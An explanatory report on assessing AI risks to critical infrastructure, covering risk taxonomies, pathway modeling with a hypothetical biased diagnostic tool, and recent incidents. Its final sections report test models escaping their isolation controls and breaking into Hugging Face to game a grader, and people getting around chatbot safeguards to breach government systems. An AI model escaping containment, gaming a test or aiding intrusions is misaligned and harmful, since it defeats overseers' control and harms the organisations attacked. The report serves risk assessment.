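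In CARMA's scheme, the failure belongs under both the economy and infrastructure. It could also affect public health, if people cannot buy their medicines, and the social fabric, if they stop trusting banks and start to hoard cash. An assessor who uses these dimensions is therefore more likely to consider harm that continues after the weekend. But the dimensions don't show who could fix the model. They also make it easy to count a loss twice, for example by entering $300 million of lost sales under both the economy and infrastructure and getting a total of $600 million.

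The weaknesses of the three lists are different enough that an assessor can sensibly use all of them. The functions suggest what needs a backup, the sectors show who is responsible for providing it, and the dimensions help the assessor check whether they stopped too early.

### The EU's definition and the academic literature

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" for the developers who have to assess it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* adopts this definition, which has three parts:

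- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that makes a model to those that build products on it.

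This differs from the usual meaning in finance, where systemic risk is the danger that linked failures bring down the whole financial system. An introductory passage in the Act includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes among its examples, so the definition covers institutions as well as equipment.

Its first part is much narrower. If the banks' fraud model was built only to detect fraud, its failure would not count as a systemic risk, however much damage it did. The Act has separate rules for some high-risk uses of AI, but the gap still matters. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It found that many involved single-purpose systems and that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities".

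The taxonomy's researchers wanted to find out which risks academics meant when they wrote about large-scale harm from AI. They searched three databases for English-language work that mentioned AI alongside phrases such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal harm". The search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, thoroughly checked the 112 most promising documents and kept 86.

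They arrived at 13 categories. Six are mainly about things that people value and could lose: democracy, fundamental rights, the economy, the environment, security, and information, which includes the ways a society forms its knowledge. The other seven are mainly about kinds of harm or their causes:

- Control: AI systems act against human interests.
- Discrimination: AI creates or deepens inequality on a large scale.
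- Governance: regulation and oversight fail because AI is complex and changes quickly.
- Harms to non-humans: animals suffer, or developers create AI that can suffer.
- Irreversible change: social structures, norms and relationships suffer lasting damage.
- Power: those who control AI gain too much military, economic or political power.
- Warfare: AI makes nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons more effective or more prone to failure.

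These categories reflect what academics discuss more than what a government should protect. "Governance" here means the failure to regulate AI, whereas CARMA uses the word for the collapse of political structures in general. Neither health nor physical infrastructure has a category, although the AI Act mentions health and critical sectors. The search terms may partly explain this, because a medical paper about wrong diagnoses could easily lack phrases like "systemic risk". The researchers describe this version as a rapid review and recorded each risk without judging whether it was plausible.

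### Elections, courts, trust and knowledge

The lists differ most in how they treat structures that nobody can photograph:

| Structure | US sectors | US functions | CARMA's six dimensions | The 13 academic categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Election infrastructure, a subsector | Conduct elections | Governance | Democracy |
| Courts and rights | Court buildings, as government facilities | Enforce the law; preserve constitutional rights | Governance | Fundamental rights |
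| Public trust | No entry | No entry | Social fabric | Democracy |
| Shared knowledge | No entry | Partly, under education and research | No separate dimension | Information |

The only US function with "trust" in its name concerns identity management, or checking that people are who they say they are. CARMA's treatment of shared knowledge is odder, because PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has a separate entry for "Collective Psychology & Epistemics", meaning how a society thinks and what it knows, but the six dimensions do not. If AI-generated fakes left people unable to tell which photographs of a war were real, an assessor would have to file that under the social fabric or governance, where a reader interested in public knowledge might not look.

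### How wide should the list be?

The case for a wide list is that institutions can fail even when their equipment works, so protecting only the equipment would miss some harms. For example, voting machines can count every ballot correctly and half the country can still refuse to accept the result. Assessors can also miss harm to institutions if they look only at effects on individuals. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* cites the argument that many subtle manipulations of political messages could together change an election's outcome without violating any individual's rights.

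The argument against counting trust as critical is that nobody knows how far it must fall before an institution has failed. Engineers can agree that a power station has failed when it stops producing electricity, but there is no similar point for the courts if the share of people who trust them drops from 60% to 50% in a year. The drop might not be bad. If journalists had just exposed judges who took bribes, one assessor might record damage to the courts and another might record a better-informed public. The assessor's politics could then decide the result, which would appear in the report as a measurement. A list of everything anyone values may also become too long to show what to protect first, like the database that included petting zoos.

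But even a short list of physical assets involves political choices. In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) point out that before engineers can calculate an expected loss, someone has to decide what counts as a loss and whose losses to include. Leaving out public trust is one such decision. Even practical lists proved contentious during the pandemic. In March 2020 CISA issued advice on which workers were critical, and some business leaders cited it to claim exemptions from orders to close workplaces. According to the Congressional Research Service, labour groups and local authorities contested some of these claims. The disputes concerned ordinary workplaces, and being classed as critical could determine whether someone had to go to work during an epidemic.

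Troxell and colleagues want assessors to keep calculating probabilities but to state their value judgements openly in their reports. These judgements cover which kinds of harm to count, whose harms to include, how to weigh the near future against the distant future, and which ways of sharing the burden are acceptable. They also want assessors to consult the people affected while deciding what to count, since those people may know of harms the experts have missed. Assessors should not treat a harm as irrelevant just because they cannot measure it.

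These are good rules, but they are better at revealing disagreements than settling them. A minister who receives two honest reports, only one of which counts trust in the courts as critical, still has to choose between them.

Observable indicators could narrow the disagreement. The severity scale of Wisakanto and colleagues describes social disruption through events such as riots in several cities or martial law. People with opposite politics can usually agree on whether such events have happened. But these events are late signs of falling trust. An assessor could look for earlier ones, such as whether losing candidates concede, whether officials obey court orders and how many people answer a jury summons.

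Counting reported AI incidents is less promising. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if the harm is directly linked to the system's behaviour. The incident database behind the study also depends on journalists, who favour stories that attract attention. Hoffmann acknowledges that some harms, such as students' overreliance on AI or the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents. A low count would therefore be weak evidence about the state of the social fabric.

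### Erosion or reform?

Brexit, the United Kingdom's departure from the EU, is a good test of these replies. Wisakanto and colleagues list it beside the Iraq War as an example of "Devastating" harm, the fourth of their six severity levels, which starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion in damage. Their table doesn't explain why Brexit belongs there. Many people in Britain would agree that it does, but 52% of voters chose to leave in the 2016 referendum, and many of them saw leaving as a reform that would restore Parliament's control over the law.

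Assessors can settle part of the argument with indicators. Economists can estimate how much trade Britain lost by leaving the EU, although they have to guess what would have happened if it had stayed. But they can't use trade figures to determine whether moving lawmaking from Brussels to London damaged governance or repaired it. Under CARMA's governance dimension, one assessor could record the loss of shared institutions as a serious deterioration while another might not record it at all.

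Stating the value judgement would help more. If the table entry were labelled "Brexit, counting only lost trade", a Leave voter could accept the estimate and still think self-government was worth the lost trade. Consulting the public would mostly confirm that the country was divided, but that is useful because it suggests that Brexit was a political choice and that the assessor should be wary of recording one side's defeat as damage to society.

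Both sides would probably agree that some things would damage the referendum itself, such as forged ballots, fake messages that sent voters to the wrong polling station, or a count nobody could check. An assessor can therefore list elections as critical and define failure as the loss of a vote that both sides can verify, whatever the result. This definition is much narrower than "democracy" or "trust", but assessors with different politics could apply it the same way.

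This is harder to do with gradual changes that nobody votes on. Suppose a government replaces its benefits officers with an AI system. Decisions take a day instead of six weeks, and the system makes no more mistakes than the officers did, but claimants can no longer talk to anyone about their case. Judged only by speed and accuracy, the change looks like an improvement. Claimants are the people who could say whether something important has been lost, so the assessor should ask them and report their answers next to the waiting times, even if those answers can't be expressed as numbers.

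## Tracing a path from an AI system to a harm to society

Once assessors have decided which structures matter, they have to work out how an AI system could damage them. CARMA's method is to write down a risk pathway step by step, from a property of the AI system to a harm in society. For example, the claim that a chatbot could cause a blackout is too vague to check until assessors specify who would use the chatbot, what they would do with it and how that would make the power fail.

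### The six elements of a pathway

Wisakanto and colleagues build each pathway from six elements. In an attack on a power grid, they could look like this:

| Element | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | A capability, body of knowledge or means of access of the AI system | The system knows a lot about the software that runs power stations |
| Hazard next to the source | The first dangerous thing that this property makes possible | The system writes working attack code despite its safeguards |
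| Intermediate steps | The events in between | A gang uses the code to enter a utility's network and sends false commands to its equipment |
| Propagation operators | The ways in which the risk spreads, grows or changes between steps | Targeted misuse: the gang turns a general ability to write code against one utility |
| Hazard next to the harm | The last dangerous event before people suffer | The grid fails |
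| Terminal aspect | The part of individual life, society or the biosphere that suffers | Society's infrastructure and institutions |

The harm is what people suffer as a result, such as a week without heating. CARMA distinguishes this from the hazard, here the grid failure, which is useful because one can happen without the other. If engineers restore power within ten minutes, the hazard has occurred but almost nobody has suffered.

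CARMA uses its terms a little loosely. It defines the fifth element as a vulnerability, but its examples, such as intruders getting into the controls of a power grid, are events. Khlaaf complains that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. The difference between a vulnerability and an event matters when an assessor estimates likelihood, because a break-in has a frequency, such as once every ten years, while old software is a reason the break-in succeeds and has no frequency of its own.

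In a footnote, Wisakanto and colleagues picture pathways that run between two surfaces. At the outer surface, AI first brings risk into society, for example through a chatbot's ability to write convincing emails to a utility's staff. At the inner surface, the harm reaches a core weakness of society, such as a region's dependence on a single large transformer.

The picture helps with deciding where to put defences. A fake email, a flaw in maintenance software and a bad forecast of demand could each lead to the loss of the same transformer. A filter that catches fake emails blocks only one of these pathways, while a spare transformer protects the region against all three, and against others that nobody has thought of. But the filter also protects the utility's payroll and its customers' bank details.

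### Searching for pathways

Assessors who simply wrote down whatever came to mind would mostly produce the scenarios they had read about in the news. CARMA therefore gives them a taxonomy to work through, with four categories of aspects:

- Capabilities: what the AI system can do, such as plan ahead or operate other software.
- Domain knowledge: expertise that could be dangerous, such as biology or the workings of critical systems.
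- Affordances: what the system's setting allows it to do, including its speed, its resources and its access to tools.
- Impact domains: where harm could end up, among individuals, in society or in the biosphere.

The version on the PRA for AI website divides these categories into ten groups and 61 aspects. Two further levels contain clusters of hazards and individual hazards, but CARMA offers these only as examples, and assessors have to add their own. They can borrow from older catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, which lists hackers' techniques. For example, an assessor could turn its entry on phishing into a scenario where AI writes a different fake email for each employee.

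For each aspect, the assessor then does what CARMA calls bottleneck analysis, which means raising that aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, holding the others fixed, and considering what new harm becomes possible. One example is the assistant that suggests prescriptions for a doctor to approve. If the hospital let it send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, a false entry in its drug library could reach patients without a doctor seeing it, even though the assistant was no more capable than before. If the assistant instead became much better at explaining its suggestions, doctors might stop checking them.

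The same exercise can start with a change in society. A chatbot that spreads rumours could become far more dangerous if people lost their trusted sources of news, even if nobody changed the chatbot.

However, holding everything else fixed is unrealistic. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models' capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An assessor who assumed an increase in only one of these abilities would underestimate the danger.

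CARMA partly deals with this by having assessors examine pairs of aspects for harms that neither could cause alone. The 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs, but an assessor can reduce the work by comparing only the ten groups, which form 45. Some dangers require three aspects. In one of CARMA's examples, an AI system can plan a sophisticated attack only because it combines logical reasoning, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. The aspects form nearly 36,000 sets of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend looking for such dangers in catalogues of known threats instead of examining every set.

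Assessors also consider harms from competence (succeeding at something people don't want) and incompetence (failing at something they do want). The workbook gives examples of both at each level of severity. For "Severe" harm, one example is criminals using a system's excellent planning to attack critical infrastructure, and another is a system that misunderstands cause and effect and makes disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant.

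An AI system's skill at a task and its lack of relevant knowledge can also combine to cause harm. Suppose a system schedules operations so efficiently that no hospital bed is ever empty, but does not take into account that managers used to keep some beds free for emergencies. Its skill at scheduling makes this omission dangerous, because it fills the beds that emergency patients would need. A test of how well it fills beds would miss the problem, because the system would get a perfect score.

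### How risks spread and change

Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 propagation operators in seven categories. The main ones are easiest to understand from examples:

| Operator | Meaning | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Small harms add up to a major one | One needless prescription a week in each of 200 hospitals makes 10,400 a year |
| Accrual | An event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over time | A failure with a 1% chance each month has a 45% chance of happening within five years |
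| Correlation | Many users or copies of a system make related decisions | Thousands of investors' AI advisers recommend selling the same share |
| Compounding | Harm appears only when something else also goes wrong | A wrong dose reaches a patient only on days when the pharmacist is ill |
| Skew | The system's decisions are biased | A loan system rejects too many applicants from one district |
| Entrainment | People come to depend on a system and put pressure on others to use it | Lawyers who use AI work faster, so their competitors have to use it too |
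| Untargeted misuse | People use a system carelessly | A programmer publishes AI-written code without checking it |
| Disalignment | Someone deliberately removes a system's guardrails | A hobbyist retrains a public model to answer dangerous questions |
| Internal opacity | Nobody can explain the system's decisions, and people start to accept them anyway | A judge relies on a risk score that no one in court can question |

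Assessors can also use operators to find new pathways. Replacing "targeted misuse" with "malfunction" in the power grid attack suggests a case in which the utility's own AI system sends the false commands by mistake. The utility's defences against intruders would not stop this.

The list describes its operators only in words, although the term "operator" sounds mathematical. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to calculate an operator's effect, estimate it by structured judgement or merely describe it, and they expect judgement to be the most common choice for steps in society. The list also mixes ways for harm to spread, such as correlation, with causes of harm, such as malfunction, and results, such as "political effect". It is therefore more useful as a set of prompts than as a theory of how harm spreads.

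CARMA also treats the operators as optional. Its recommended protocol for a standard assessment includes pairs of aspects but not the operators. An assessor who follows it could easily miss how a small fault in one hospital becomes a national problem.

### A biased medical system, traced forwards

Wisakanto and colleagues sketch a pathway in which biased medical decisions grow into a public health problem. They name the operators but give no figures, so the following details are hypothetical.

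Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI tool to decide which patients with chest pain need heart tests. The developer trained it mostly on men's records. Each hospital sees 100 men and 100 women with serious heart disease every year, and the tool misses eight of the men and 16 of the women. Doctors catch half of these mistakes, so four men and eight women at each hospital go home undiagnosed every year.

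Forward chaining starts with the AI system and follows the consequences. The source aspect is the tool's ability to generalise from past records, and the hazard linked to it is skew, because the tool misses twice as many women as men. Khlaaf gives a similar example, a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others.

The next step is accumulation. Each hospital leaves four more women than men undiagnosed in a year, a difference its managers could easily put down to chance. Across 100 hospitals, it comes to 400 women a year, or 2,000 in five years. (CARMA's own account of the example calls this step accrual, but describes it in the words that its list of operators uses for accumulation.)

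Correlation makes the mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a woman the tool missed goes to another hospital for a second opinion. If that hospital used a different tool that also missed 16% of women, but made its mistakes independently, fewer than three women in 100 would be missed by both tools. If both hospitals use the same tool, it will probably give her the same wrong answer. Health officials who compare hospitals won't notice anything unusual either, because all the hospitals have the same problem.

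Then medical practice adapts to the tool, which is entrainment. After a few years, doctors have come to trust it and catch only a quarter of its mistakes. Each hospital now sends home six men and 12 women undiagnosed, so the national gap between women and men has grown from 400 to 600 missed diagnoses a year. More men go undiagnosed too, although the tool was never biased against them.

By this point, hospitals have no reliable way of finding heart disease in women, which is the hazard closest to the harm. The terminal aspect is people's physical health, and the harm is the heart attacks that treatment would have prevented.

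An event tree would add a branch at each point where someone could have stopped the harm. For example, the pathway could have ended if the hospitals had tested the tool separately on men and women before buying it.

### The same system, traced backwards

Backward chaining means starting with the harm, in this case women dying of undiagnosed heart disease, and looking for everything that could lead to it. In a fault tree, this harm occurs only if nobody finds the disease at the first visit and nobody finds it afterwards.

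The first visit can fail because the tool misses the disease and the doctor agrees with it, or because a nurse puts a woman's chest pain down to anxiety and sends her home before anyone uses the tool. The forward pass could not have found the second cause because it started with the tool. Fixing the tool would not help these women. Their illness is also missing from the hospital's records, so a future version trained on those records could be even worse at recognising it.

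The other half of the tree suggests a safeguard. If a nurse phoned every patient two weeks later and caught two-thirds of the undiagnosed cases, missed cases at each hospital would fall from 12 women and six men to four women and two men. The gap across the country would shrink from 600 women a year to 200. The call would work whether the tool, the doctor or the nurse made the original mistake.

The assessor would then have to consider how the call could fail. If the hospitals use another AI system to decide whom to phone, and it skips patients the heart tool scored as low risk, the women who most need a call would not get one.

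In engineering, a minimal cut set is the smallest combination of failures enough to cause a disaster. When the phone call was independent of the tool, the tool had to miss the disease, the doctor had to agree and the call had to fail. With the new system, the tool's mistake also cancels the call, so the first two failures are enough.

The backward pass can also miss things. An assessor who starts with deaths at one hospital might never find out that 99 others use the same tool. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using both passes, partly because assessors can work backwards to check whether the forward analysis is complete.

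### A shorter kind of pathway

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin borrows CARMA's term "risk pathway modeling" but uses a much simpler model. Each pathway has a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart of one scenario. Chin covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and conflict between countries.

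For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The biological weapons flowchart shows where to intervene. Developers can limit what biological design tools can do, and governments can prepare to contain a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. It displaces human workers, who then lose their autonomy. Intervening early is difficult because most people want capable AI.

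Chin calls a model's capability the hazard, whereas CARMA treats the capability as a source of hazards. CARMA's distinction is more useful, because the same knowledge of biology that could contribute to harm can also help someone develop a vaccine. Jackson and colleagues likewise describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

The three-part model also doesn't suit every risk. Chin acknowledges that environmental damage builds up continuously, with no single event setting it off. For conflict between countries, the "event" entry is that any event could trigger it.

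Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it falls on outsiders. The dimensions are meant to suggest general countermeasures, but some of the labels are odd. For example, Chin classes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", which the paper defines as falling mainly on those directly involved, and this doesn't fit the victims of a pandemic.

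Chin adds a historical comparison for each risk. For biological weapons, it is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Such cases show that people can cause this kind of harm, but they are weak evidence about how much harm AI would add.

In Chin's form, the heart tool would take three lines: a biased tool, missed diagnoses and deaths. That is short enough that a busy minister might read it, but it leaves out why 100 hospitals made the same mistake and why the doctors stopped noticing, which are the parts a health ministry could do something about. Chin does not claim the models are complete, and acknowledges that they cover one scenario per risk and contain no probabilities.

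### Many rough pathways or a few detailed ones?

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop that produced two arguments for CARMA's choice of breadth over depth. First, an assessment that covers only some scenarios tends to underestimate the total risk, so its result is at best a lower limit. Second, a more detailed model needs more data. If the data are poor, the extra detail makes the result look more accurate than it is, and small changes in the assumptions can change it a lot.

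In the heart example, a rough pathway was enough to suggest phoning patients after two weeks, and knowing the tool's error rate more precisely would not have improved the idea. Deciding whether the hospitals should stop using the tool requires much more detail, because withdrawing it could also lead to deaths.

CARMA also divides some subjects more finely than others. Of the 61 aspects, 32 are capabilities of the AI system, including eight under reasoning. Only six concern society, which the method is meant to protect, and one of those six, "Societal Infrastructure & Institutions", has to cover power grids, courts, banks and hospitals. An assessor who gave every aspect equal time would spend eight times as long on the AI system's reasoning as on all of these institutions together. Assessors could correct this imbalance by also going through CISA's list of national critical functions.

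### A plausible story is not evidence

A pathway can sound convincing without being likely. Suppose it has six links, and each has an 80% chance of holding if the previous ones do. The whole pathway then has only about a 26% chance of holding. Adding details makes a story easier to picture, but every detail is another thing that has to be true. The same harm may have other causes, so it can still be likely even if this pathway is not.

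Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is fortunately little empirical evidence on catastrophic risks from AI, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but AI has not yet caused the catastrophes that models of AI risk describe. Nobody can show that these models are accurate without such catastrophes to compare them with, and the models are meant to prevent them.

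This objection is much weaker for some pathways than for others. In the heart example, researchers could check nearly every link before anyone died. They could run the tool on old records of men and women whose diagnoses are known, count the hospitals that use it, and compare how many of its mistakes doctors catch in their first month of using it and in their third year.

The attack on the power grid is harder to check. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team that gets past an AI system's safety filter in 30% of attempts. An assessor can use this result as partial evidence for one link in the path, but it doesn't help estimate whether the utility would notice the intruders or how long the blackout would last.

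Wisakanto and colleagues consider the two ends of the chain the hardest to assess, because the inside of an AI system is hard to interpret and harm spreads through society in complex ways. The middle, where the system meets its immediate surroundings, is easier to understand. This is a problem for a societal threat assessment, because the links where harm spreads through society are among those with the least evidence. They acknowledge in PRA for AI that the full causal pathways "often remain uncertain or unknowable".

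The best defence of the method is that critics can challenge specific parts of a written pathway. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a forum post, makes this argument using the history of nuclear power. When work began on the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, one technical adviser wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the finished study fiercely, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings. But because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could challenge particular data and modelling choices.

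That is a good reason to write pathways down, but it isn't evidence that they are correct. Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record their evidence and assumptions for each pathway. Assessors could also help readers by labelling every link as tested, inferred from similar cases or guessed. In the heart example, the tool's error rate could be tested, while the claim that doctors will come to trust it too much might have to be inferred from other kinds of automation.

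### What CARMA has tested

There is little published evidence on how well the method works in practice. Wisakanto and colleagues report that experts from high-risk industries reviewed the framework during its development. The reviewers liked that it breaks complex scenarios into steps, documents uncertainty and works in both directions. They suggested that assessors practise on calibration exercises before a real assessment.

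In April 2025 the workbook was in initial user testing, and CARMA planned to publish case studies. It does not appear to have published the test results or a complete assessment of a real AI system. Jackson and colleagues praise the method but cite no trial of it.

CARMA's taxonomy would be fairly easy to test. Two teams could use it to assess the same AI system separately, while a third team spent the same number of hours brainstorming without it. If the first two teams found very different pathways, the results would depend more on the assessors than on the AI system. If outside experts judged the third team's pathways to be just as important, working through the taxonomy's 61 aspects would hardly be worth the effort.

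## Direct harm to a critical structure

In direct harm, the shortest of CARMA's four routes, an AI system's output or action damages a critical structure, and no other system has to fail first. For example, an AI system directly harms a city's water supply if it sends a wrong command that stops the pumps. If a hospital then closes for lack of water, the closure is a later step in a cascade.

Direct harm has three main causes:

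- Misuse: someone uses an AI system to do damage, such as breaking into the utility's network to stop the pumps.
- Failure: the AI system does its job badly, such as misreading a sensor and stopping the pumps.
- Unwanted competence: the AI system does something well that nobody wanted, such as stopping the pumps every evening because the utility told it to save electricity.

Fixing one cause of harm can make another worse. For example, a more capable model will probably misread fewer sensors, but it will also be more useful to a hacker.

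### A false emergency alert

Suppose an AI system sends a city's emergency alerts. It misreads a gauge and warns 500,000 people that a dam has burst. Thousands drive toward higher ground, and two die in crashes. The roads jam so badly that an ambulance reaches a heart attack patient half an hour late.

The warning service fails as soon as the false alert goes out, because its job is to send true warnings. The panic and the crashes also count as direct harm, because people are doing what the alert told them to do and nothing else has to break first. This is less obvious, since the panic also depends on whether people believe the alert and how quickly the police correct it. The late ambulance is a later step, because the road network has to fail first.

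This line is slightly arbitrary, and assessors could draw it elsewhere without much trouble as long as they count each death only once. The cause of the alert matters more. If a prankster used AI to break in and send it, the city needs better protection against intruders. If the developer rewarded the system for the share of residents who respond to its alerts, the system might learn to describe every flooded cellar as a burst dam, which better gauges and passwords would not prevent.

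### People misusing AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Barrientos reports in *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* that the attacker acted alone and that Claude carried out 75% of the attack commands. The article also reports that the breach affected the data of 195 million citizens, but Mexico has fewer people than that, so the figure probably counts records rather than people.

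According to the news site Live Science, Claude helped find weaknesses and write code, while ChatGPT helped analyze the stolen documents, producing 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers. The human work included getting around Claude's safeguards, which took 40 minutes, and feeding the reports back to Claude. A strategist at Gambit, a security company that studied the breach, expected recovery to take weeks to months and rebuilding trust to take years.

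People did even less of the work in an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. The operator assembled a group of AI agents that could run up to eight subordinate agents at once. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. On 13 August, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but did not blame a particular state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

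Accounts of this attack differ on whether the agents entered critical organisations or only scanned them. Lagonsin writes that the agents "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes them only as scanning these organisations for weaknesses. Until the evidence improves, an assessor should record the theft of government data as established and the entry into energy companies as disputed.

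Attacks on American water systems in the same month did disrupt service. Some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Dozens of utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly caused a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the wider electricity supply. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, describes the disruption from these attacks as limited.

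On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and other machinery. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes the activity as probable reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption, but does not identify the hackers.

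AI's role is well documented in Mexico and Taiwan, but the established damage there is stolen data. The water attacks disrupted a service people need every day, but AI's role in them is uncertain.

### AI failing at its task

Errors, malfunctions and bias are the most prominent cause of harm in the incident database that Hoffmann studied. But few of the cases investigated in depth concern an essential service, and the most instructive ones are from before 2025.

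A state programme in Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities received, based on their answers to a health questionnaire. Many people's hours fell drastically although their needs had not changed since the previous year. According to Hoffmann, scrutiny in court revealed that the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had made wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

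This is a nearly pure case of direct harm. The algorithm's output was a number of hours of help, so an error meant that someone who needed help didn't get it. Because the algorithm was far simpler than a modern chatbot, the case provides little evidence about how often today's systems fail, but it does show how long a failure can last. People complained for some time, yet neither the state agency nor the supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

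In the United Kingdom, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

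The harm in this case was direct, even though the reviewers also had to fail before anyone was harmed. Their only job was to check the software, so they were part of the same service. If every human check counted as a separate system, hardly any harm from AI would be direct, because most organisations have someone who is supposed to check what their AI systems do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is concerned about similar failures in physical infrastructure. Its *Navigating the uncharted* lists overreliance as a research priority and warns that people could come to depend on AI for critical decisions about energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications. The institute presents this as a possibility and gives no example of a grid that failed this way. The shortage of cases is mildly reassuring, since a blackout is much harder to overlook than a wrong number of care hours.

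### AI doing something nobody wanted

The best evidence of unwanted competence comes from AI developers' reports on their own accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data.

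The models were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the models already had the correct answer, but had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised.

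Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the incident "shows the problem of misspecified goals". The failure is hard to attribute to a lack of skill, because the models could break into computer systems, which is the ability OpenAI wanted to test.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says the models ran without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse, but had been through their normal safety training.

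OpenAI describes a similar mistake at the same testing partner, Irregular. The models were told to attack a simulated target and that they had no internet access. They did have access, and the target's made-up name happened to be a real domain.

The two kinds of accident call for different precautions. Irregular's staff could have prevented their accident by disconnecting the test environment. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, but they found a way out, so it also needs models that stop when a task would require breaking into someone else's computers.

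None of these reports describes damage to a hospital or a power grid, but that was partly luck. If the made-up name had belonged to a hospital, the same mistake would have led the models to target it. However, all these models were running with reduced safeguards in tests designed to bring out their hacking skills, so assessors can't estimate from these incidents how often a model in ordinary use would do the same.

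### What would have happened without AI?

Some of the damage in these cases would have happened without AI. The counterfactual test attributes to AI only the harm beyond that. Suppose hackers would break into 10 water utilities a year without AI and 14 with it. The test attributes 4 break-ins to AI, even if the hackers used it in all 14.

The share of the work that AI does is therefore a poor guide to the harm it adds. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign. But the article also notes that China had maintained access to large parts of US critical infrastructure for years. If the same spies could have run the campaign without AI in a few more months, AI mainly saved them time.

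The water attacks raise the same issue. Experts told Sabin that AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need, but that the weaknesses already exist. Siemens, which makes the controllers named in the agencies' warning, said the warning described no new vulnerabilities, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*. AI's contribution may still be significant, because a weakness that only 50 experts can exploit becomes much more dangerous if 5,000 amateurs can too. AI probably helped the one person who attacked nine agencies in Mexico more than it would help a state with hundreds of trained hackers.

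An assessor would need to compare an AI system's failures with those of the people or older systems that would otherwise have done the work. In Arkansas, this means finding out how many people received the wrong number of hours before the algorithm was introduced. If the earlier method had also been wrong for 19% of people, the algorithm would have added no errors overall, although it might have harmed different people.

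Unwanted competence is often the easiest cause of harm to assess. For example, nobody at OpenAI would have broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, so nearly all the harm from that break-in is attributable to AI.

The test can mislead when several AI systems could do the same job. Suppose a gang needs a chatbot to attack a power station, and any of three would do. If one developer withdraws its chatbot, the gang uses another. Each developer can truthfully say its own product made no difference, even though the attack would not have happened without AI.

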